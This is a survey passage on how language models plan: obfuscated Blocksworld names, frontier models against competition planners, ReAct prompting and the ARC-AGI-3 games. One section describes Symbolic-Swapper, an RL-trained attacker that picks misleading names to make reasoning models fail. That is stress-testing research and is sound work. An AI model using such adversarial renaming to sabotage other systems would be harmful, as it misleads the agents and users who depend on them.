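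When a problem's rules are written down, a validator can also help the model while it is planning. In one experiment, a sound validator checked each plan and sent the model feedback so it could try again. On the longer Blocksworld problems, o1-preview's score rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and in Sokoban it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. Some of this comes from having more tries. If o1-preview had a 23.6% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem on every try, seven tries without feedback would solve about 85% of them ($1 - 0.764^7$). But its chance was much lower on the longest problems, so the feedback probably helped too. o1-mini improved much less on the Blocksworld problems, from 0.9% to 10%.

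### Frontier models against competition planners

By 2025 PlanBench's small problems were too easy to tell the best models apart. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) therefore used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the exact tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks and can require plans of more than a thousand steps.

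Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, plus a short checklist of requirements, such as that each action must be possible in the state where it occurs. The prompt also included two solved examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, which showed what a plan looks like but not how to solve tasks in the domain being tested. The models had no tools and one attempt per task. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

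The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners. LAMA is a common baseline in this research, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each system solved. For the language models, the second number is how many they solved after random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The renaming doesn't affect the planners.

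| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 27 / 14 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
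| Rovers (planetary vehicles collecting data) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 38 / 34 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages by road) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 16 / 9 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 157 / 93 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

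OpenAI's models improved sharply. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random strings, while GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. Some of the models' plans were very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found in the elevator domain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the most in the table, but its advantage varies by domain. Compared with Scorpion Maidu, it solved 45 more tasks across four domains, mostly in Childsnack and Spanner, and 34 fewer across the other four. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. The planners still do better in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and, by a small margin, Transport. In Rovers, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best planner also differs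 by domain, so running all three on every task would solve at least 253.

Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If every task were a coin toss, a model's total would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{360 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 9.5 tasks. The true figure is smaller, because some tasks are almost certain successes or failures. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could be due to chance, and so could its drop of 14 tasks under obfuscation. In Transport, it solved four more tasks with random strings than with ordinary names. GPT-5's drop of 53 tasks and DeepSeek-R1's drop of 64 are too large to be due to chance.

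A model can recognise a familiar task even when it is obfuscated with random strings. Gemini's readable traces show that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from its structure alone, for example recognising Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recalling a known domain, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. This is good evidence that the model can plan from unfamiliar rules without first matching them to a familiar domain.

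Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces for the obfuscated tasks, where the names are meaningless, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A higher limit might therefore have further reduced the drop in performance on these tasks.

The comparison covers only one kind of planning and ignores differences in computing resources. A planner runs on a single CPU core and often finishes in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The tasks also didn't require short plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first, which can waste moves. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so their totals from early 2026 may understate what language models can do now.

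### Which names cause the trouble

Random strings remove the help that familiar words give, and misleading words may do further harm by suggesting the wrong relations between actions. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen team. They used 300 four-block Blocksworld problems and added 14 new sets of names to the original mystery names. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the problems with ordinary names, but its score on the same problems with replacement names ranged from 5% to 47%.

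The model did worst when the actions had related names, either pairs such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest", or names that all came from one setting, such as a court case. It did better when the names were unrelated. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that related names make it harder for the model to ignore what the words usually mean. "Plant" and "harvest", for example, imply an order of events that the written rules may contradict.

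One set used random strings as names. QwQ-32B explicitly recognised these problems as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000, so its training data probably included some version of the obfuscated problems. Random names can therefore be easier than misleading ones for one model, but GPT-4 and o1-preview did worse with random names. A model's score on one set of obfuscated names is weak evidence of how it would handle another.

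Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked inside the network to see how the model handles renamed actions. At each layer, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for each action name at different points in the trace. The representations of the same action under different names became more alike as the trace went on, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Around that point, the model usually stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans.

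To test whether this change helps with planning, the researchers took representations from late in successful traces and inserted them early in new ones. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, so the adapted representations contribute to the solution. QwQ's base model adapted in almost the same way when given the same traces, though slightly more slowly. Reasoning training apparently taught the model to write traces long enough to use an ability the base model already had.

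The effect of renaming also grows as more names are changed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (October 2026) renamed progressively more of the facts in Blocksworld problems. They left the possible actions and the shortest plans unchanged, which separates the difficulty of the names from the difficulty of the problem. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every fact had a new name. The answers contained more badly formed actions and more actions that were impossible in the current state, but none was a refusal to plan. Even with ordinary names, the score was well below what the best reasoning models achieve on small Blocksworld problems, so the drop may not be the same size for them.

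### Searching for the worst names

People chose the names in these experiments or generated them randomly. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) instead trained a model to find names that make other models fail. Their system, Symbolic-Swapper, uses a Llama model with only 3 billion weights as the attacker.

The attacker reads a description of a planning task and proposes new names for its actions, facts and objects. A program inserts these names into a problem, which a reasoning model tries to solve. The attacker earns a reward of 2 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the plan fails, it also earns up to 0.5 for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. Duplicate or missing names always incur a small penalty. GRPO then makes the attacker more likely to propose the sets of names that earned higher rewards. Sometimes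 another model reads a failed attempt and describes which names contributed to the failure, and the attacker's next prompt may include that description. A conventional solver confirms that each renamed problem in the final tests still has a solution.

The training used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the victim, partly because running R1 thousands of times would have cost too much. Obadinma and Zhu then tested other models on three easy tasks. In Unlock, an agent in a small grid has to fetch a key and open a door. In Go To Object, it has to reach one of two objects. The third task is Blocksworld. The table shows how often a model found a working plan from a single prompt:

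| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Names from Symbolic-Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Unlock | gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 80% | 55% |
| Go To Object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Go To Object | gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 94% | 81% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
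| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 21% | 12% |

The search made the largest difference in the two grid tasks. Random words alone would have understated how much R1 depended on the names in Unlock, where it still solved 73% of the problems. In Blocksworld, random words caused most of the drop, and the search lowered o4-mini's score by only four more points. The names found by the search also lowered the scores of OpenAI models, although the attacker had trained only against a DeepSeek model. On the grid tasks, gpt-oss-120b was much less vulnerable than R1. The weaknesses therefore seem partly shared across model families and partly specific to each.

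Feedback from the environment helped in the grid tasks. When R1 chose one action at a time and saw the result before choosing the next, it solved 53% of the Unlock problems and 92% of the Go To Object problems with the same confusing names. In Blocksworld, however, R1 scored only 16% this way, compared with 33% when it wrote the whole plan at once. Choosing one action at a time also lowered its score when the names were ordinary.

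In Go To Object, R1 averaged about 61 uses of words such as "wait" per trace with the original names, about 34 with invented names it handled well, and about 4 with invented names it failed on. When it failed, it seems to have stopped correcting itself. The pattern was weaker in Blocksworld, where the corresponding averages were 45, 68 and 43.

One Blocksworld trace shows a different failure, in which R1 interpreted the relevant rule correctly but didn't follow it. The problem was to rebuild a tower of four blocks, with names such as "suddenlyfurnacesundermine" for one block being on another. R1 considered a plan that began by lifting the third block off the top block, although the top block was not underneath it. It checked the initial state, found that the action was impossible, and considered whether it had misidentified the objects. It then gave the plan as its answer anyway.

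### Understanding the rules and using them

Obadinma and Zhu tested this difference more systematically by separating inferring what the names mean from planning. They asked a model to work out an ordinary name for each invented one from the task description, then rewrote the task with the model's own translations and asked it for a plan. In Go To Object, o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98%, almost its original score. Another model judged that 82% of the translated names matched the originals in meaning. R1 also planned well again on this task after translating the names. Both models could infer what the names meant and could plan once the names were clear, but they failed much more often when they had to do both at once.

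In Blocksworld the recovery was partial. R1 rose from 33% to 55%, against 89% with the original names, and o4-mini rose from 40% to 64%, against 92%. The translations were also less accurate, with only about half of the names matching, so poor understanding of the rules may account for much of the remaining gap.

Performance may also recover because rewriting the task in ordinary words brings back phrases that appeared many times in training, such as picking something up and then holding it. The models may depend on these phrases to plan, even when they can explain each rule correctly. The experiment can't distinguish this from the difficulty of interpreting and planning at the same time. In either case, a model's correct explanation of the rules is weak evidence that it will follow them throughout a plan.

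GPT-4 failed with a dictionary in 2023–24, an apparently opposite result, but it had to apply the dictionary itself while it planned, whereas o4-mini received a task that already used the translated names. GPT-4 also had no reasoning training and faced the harder of the two tasks.

None of this shows how the strongest models would respond to such an attack. Obadinma and Zhu tested R1, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model, all from 2025. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very little, while R1 lost about 40% of the tasks it had solved, so Gemini would probably also resist misleading names better than R1. But this evidence is indirect, because random strings don't suggest a wrong meaning and weren't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses.

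### Handing the plan to a planner

Confusing names matter in practice because real software often has them. A program may label its functions with arbitrary codes, and a robot may generate names for actions it has learned. If the rules are clear enough to write in PDDL, a language model can translate them and a conventional program can do the planning.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested this arrangement and later added models from 2026. The language model reads an English description and writes the problem in PDDL. A planner then looks for a solution, and the model can use error messages to revise its PDDL up to four times. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% when it wrote the plan itself and 100% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% without the planner and 97.3% with it.

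GPT-5.4's low score when working alone may understate its planning ability. It averaged about 28% on four PlanBench sets, while the much smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% in the same experiments. A difference in how the models were run or graded seems more likely than such a large loss of planning ability. GPT-5-mini also graded the plans, by comparing each with a reference solution, and no validator such as VAL was used for the grading. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers to the mystery problems three times, the scores differed by up to six points.

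## Planning without worked examples or instructions

A conventional planner needs written rules, which often don't exist. A person can learn an unfamiliar game or program without them by trying things. Before reasoning training, language models failed even when much less information was missing from their prompts. In 2024 GPT-4 solved none of 60 simulated household tasks when its demonstrations showed a different kind of task. By November 2026 the best models could win unfamiliar games that came with no instructions, although their scores depend heavily on how much of their own reasoning the harness retains. People still do better on some visual puzzles, including one where a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable without warning.

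### ReAct prompting

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early and widely copied way of getting a language model to act. The model writes an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next action. ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", also lets the model write thoughts. If $A$ is the set of actions that the environment accepts and $L$ is the set of all possible texts, the model can choose anything from $A \cup L$. A thought adds to the text that the model works from but doesn't change the environment.

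One of Yao and colleagues' tests was AlfWorld, a household simulated in text. A typical task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet, and the model can see what a cabinet contains only after going to it. The prompt contained one or two complete games, with a person's thoughts written between the actions. With this prompt, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had a success rate 34 percentage points higher than earlier systems trained on thousands of games. The researchers attributed the improvement to combining reasoning with acting.

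Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested that explanation by changing one part of the demonstrations at a time. They left the new task and the simulator alone. AlfWorld has six kinds of task: putting an object somewhere, doing the same with two objects, and cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the more expensive models 60. None of the four had reasoning training. The table shows the share of games they won:

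| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| One of the two from another kind of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
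| Both from another kind of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| One from each of the six kinds | 32% | prompt too long | 23.3% | 50% |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from alternating thoughts with actions, because all three GPT models did better with the thoughts collected at the start. The content of the thoughts also made little difference for the GPT models, which did about as well with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. But Claude 3 Opus's score fell by almost half with the stock phrase, a drop too large to attribute to chance in 60 games.

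The similarity between demonstration and task mattered far more. When both demonstrations came from another kind of task, every model fell below 7%. Adding demonstrations from other kinds of task did little harm as long as one from the same kind of task remained.

This collapse may have occurred because the model didn't know the commands it needed. The original prompt showed the available commands only through the demonstrations, so a model that had to heat something might never have seen the command for heating. Two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the demonstrations showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do it with two, the model's success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though it had seen every command it needed and only had to repeat the procedure. When the demonstrations showed heating, which includes putting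 food in a microwave, and the task was simply to put an object somewhere, the rate fell from 18% to zero.

### Demonstrating a method

A demonstration can also explain a general method step by step, in the hope that the model will apply it to other problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* with a very easy version of Blocksworld. All the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the model only has to pick up the blocks in the right order and stack them. The demonstrations showed towers of two or three blocks, while the test problems required towers of 3 to 20.

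GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the 261 problems without a demonstration and 59.3% with demonstrations of this exact stacking procedure. An explanation of what makes a plan valid, with an example that tracked the state after each action, raised the score only to 6.9%. Stechly and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help only when they are very close to the problem. But a demonstration of the general Blocksworld method, which first puts every block on the table and then builds the towers, raised the score to 51.3%, which fits poorly with that conclusion.

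Their evidence from tower height is more convincing. A person who has learned to stack three blocks in order can stack ten the same way, but the accuracy of all three models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus) dropped steeply beyond a handful of blocks with every prompt. Errors accumulating over longer plans could explain some of the drop, but the demonstrations still did not give the models a procedure that worked reliably for towers of all heights.

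Reasoning models generate their own intermediate steps, so they have less need for worked examples in the prompt. The advice to omit such examples altogether goes back to *DeepSeek-R1*. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) repeats it on the grounds that examples lower R1's performance on complex tasks. A plausible reason is that the model imitates a short example instead of producing the long reasoning trace that training rewarded.

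The advice to leave out worked examples doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels from negative to positive rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. The boundaries between levels are a convention, which a model can learn better from examples than by reasoning.

By 2025, language models largely no longer needed similar demonstrations to plan. GPT-5 solved more than half of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks with solved examples from other domains, while GPT-4 had won no AlfWorld games in a similar set-up. However, GPT-5's prompts stated every rule.

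### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 also omits the rules. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the option to click a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the goal is. The model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covers only how to reply.

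Each game has several levels. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine it with new mechanisms. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Automated tests checked that random play would almost never win a level beyond the first. Twenty-five games are public. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The official scores come from 55 of the private games.

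The score compares the model's actions with those of people who also saw the game for the first time. If the median person who finished a level needed $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. Reasoning costs nothing, since only moves in the game count. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels carry more weight: level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on.

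Suppose a game has five levels, each of which takes people 10 actions. A model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} \approx 11\%.$$

The official test also stops a model that uses five times as many actions as people on a level. A model that finished every level just within this limit would score $(1/5)^2$, or 4%. A low score can therefore mean either that the model never worked out the game or that it did so slowly.

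ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players of one public game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Across the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance.

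### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March, no leading model reached 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports slightly different launch-day figures, also below 1%. On games with five or six levels, a model that finished only the first level of each game, as quickly as people do, would score between about 5% and 7%.

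The following scores come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the dates listed there:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
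| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model 5.8%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.6% in November. Yet Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and the DeepSeek model 78.1% on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, in which a model sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Inferring a rule from examples chosen for them is apparently much easier for these models than finding out which actions would reveal the rule.

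Researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects a general ability to learn new games. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the test's format became public. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the model's score to strong logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and it improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had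 also improved on Witness as a whole.

Ning's suspicion has a precedent. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its trace that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. These are the test's standard colour codes, but the prompt never mentioned them. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the model's training data contained many such puzzles. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 protect against memorised solutions, but they can't rule out practice on thousands of similar invented games. A score near 100% therefore shows that a model can learn the rules of a new game of this type, but it is weaker evidence about situations unlike ARC-AGI-3.

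### Wrong theories of the game

Recordings of each game show more about how models fail than the scores do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

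Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had found the action that turned the container by the fourth move and one that poured paint by the sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea. Misleading names in obfuscated planning problems can cause a similar mistake, but here the models inferred the wrong rules from a visual resemblance.

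In the third kind of failure, a model won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, though its reasoning relied on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets on the same theory.

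Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when the theory was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because its scored runs returned no reasoning traces, so ARC Prize had to prompt it in separate runs to explain itself.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers refer to coloured mechanisms and their lengths. Notes like this link an action to its purpose, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do. Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra in July, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise.

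When its harness preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for the fights and the patrols, and finally one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These runs measure the model together with its tools, and the human testers had no comparable tools.

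### What the model keeps between moves

The harness matters because a player has to learn the rules over dozens of moves. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored far lower than it expected, and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

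The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most the last 42 pictures. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so the model could lose sight of the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was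 better.

This also casts some doubt on the conclusions drawn about GPT-5.5 from the recordings. A model that can't access its earlier reasoning will naturally keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, so some of GPT-5.5's failure to commit to a theory may have come from the harness.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the private games. In its Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The company lets users set how much effort the model puts into reasoning:

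| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning effort helped a great deal when earlier reasoning was discarded, presumably because the model had to work out so much again on every turn, but it hardly mattered when the reasoning was preserved. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with hidden reasoning turned off than with low effort, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness kept.

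The score therefore rose from 62.7% to 99.9% because the same model could use its earlier thinking, without hints about the games. Human testers could also remember their earlier thinking between moves. The higher score is the better measure of whether Astra can work out and win an unfamiliar game, because the lower one also depends on how well it writes notes for itself. ARC Prize keeps both scores because the Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should manage under those conditions.

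Other harnesses do give hints. Before the launch, Duke University researchers built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule is to exclude harnesses made for the test and accept general settings open to every user. He concedes that this makes comparisons between companies less even. GPT-6's listed score, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so small differences among the November scores may reflect settings as much as models.

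### Puzzles that people still solve more reliably

The ARC-AGI-3 games are now too easy to show a gap between the best models and people, but two other tests from 2026 still show one. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) tests reasoning about spatial relations that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a loop of rope is knotted. In some tasks the model answers a question about a picture. In others it acts step by step, such as turning pipe segments until they all connect or moving the ends of ropes until none cross.

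| | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, easy level | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Planning, easy level | 81.9% | 99.9% |
| Planning, hard level | 17.7% | not tested |

Across both levels, Astra solved 49.8% of the planning tasks, while the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 19.8%. Astra did worst at untangling ropes, where it solved 20.7%. On the easy level, it matched people at connecting pipes and rearranging blocks, so the gap between Astra and people varies by task. The human scores come from five annotators tested on an earlier release, which supplied most of the easy tasks. Nobody has shown that people do well on the hard level.

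Models also misread the rules in these tasks. In the block task, any block may swap places with the empty cell, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open model, InternVL3.5, often moved only blocks next to that cell, as in a sliding puzzle. Ge and colleagues attribute 67% of the failures they examined here to misunderstanding the task. In the pipe task, 90% of the failures came from misreading the picture, so a low planning score on a visual test doesn't always reflect poor planning.

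*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on moves whose harmful effects become visible only later. It has 114 levels in six puzzle games, grouped into 16 objectives. The model sees screenshots, uses a mouse and keyboard, and has an hour to complete all the levels of an objective. Its only instruction is to complete them.

One human player completed all 16 objectives. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 and scored 91.7% averaged over the six games. GPT-6 Sol scored 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1%. The other seven general-purpose models completed no objectives above medium difficulty. Allowing models to write programs raised some scores and lowered others, but did not change Astra's.

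The hard version of Bolt Unscrew was the only objective that no model completed. The player removes screws to release boards and has only a few free holes to put them in. Releasing a board can free more holes, but once every hole is full, the level is lost, and the game doesn't indicate this. No model finished more than four of the eight levels.

The human player also reached dead ends, in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, but changed approach afterwards. On the fourth hard level, the player got stuck without releasing a board, tried a different opening and won on the third attempt. Astra, in the version that allowed programs, reached the same kind of dead end five times in a row and won on the eighth attempt. Astra did far better than the human in another game, Nut and Bolt, where it solved the hardest level in 65 changes to the board and the human took 431. Keeping track of visible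 progress helps in that game, but in Bolt Unscrew it helps to keep holes free, which doesn't look like progress.

To find out why models get stuck, Zhang and colleagues restored saved positions and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue. It recovered by itself from only 8 of 24 lost positions, and usually explained the rejected moves as missed clicks and tried again. When the researchers told it that the position was lost, it recovered in 23 of 24 cases, but no run completed the level. In another experiment, three versions of GPT-5.6 retried lost levels with their earlier attempt erased, kept in full or summarised. All 126 retries failed. All 24 summaries the researchers examined attributed the failure to faulty clicks or missing observations, and none mentioned that the free holes had run out.

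Missing instructions explain only a small part of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules of each game, it could state 88% of the rules correctly, up from 43%, but it completed only 60% of the levels, up from 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol could read on the card that a screw needs an empty hole, but it still had to predict whether filling the last empty hole would release a board. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these experiments with Astra, so the results don't show whether Astra's remaining failures have the same cause.

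## Longer problems and accumulating errors

A problem can get harder just by getting longer, because one wrong step can ruin a plan. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles and failed completely on larger ones. Critics found faults in the tests, including puzzles that have no solution, but a replication without those faults reproduced part of the result. Many failures on long problems are mistakes in carrying out a method the model knows. Others, such as those in 2026 on Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, look more like failures to find a working plan.

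### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$.

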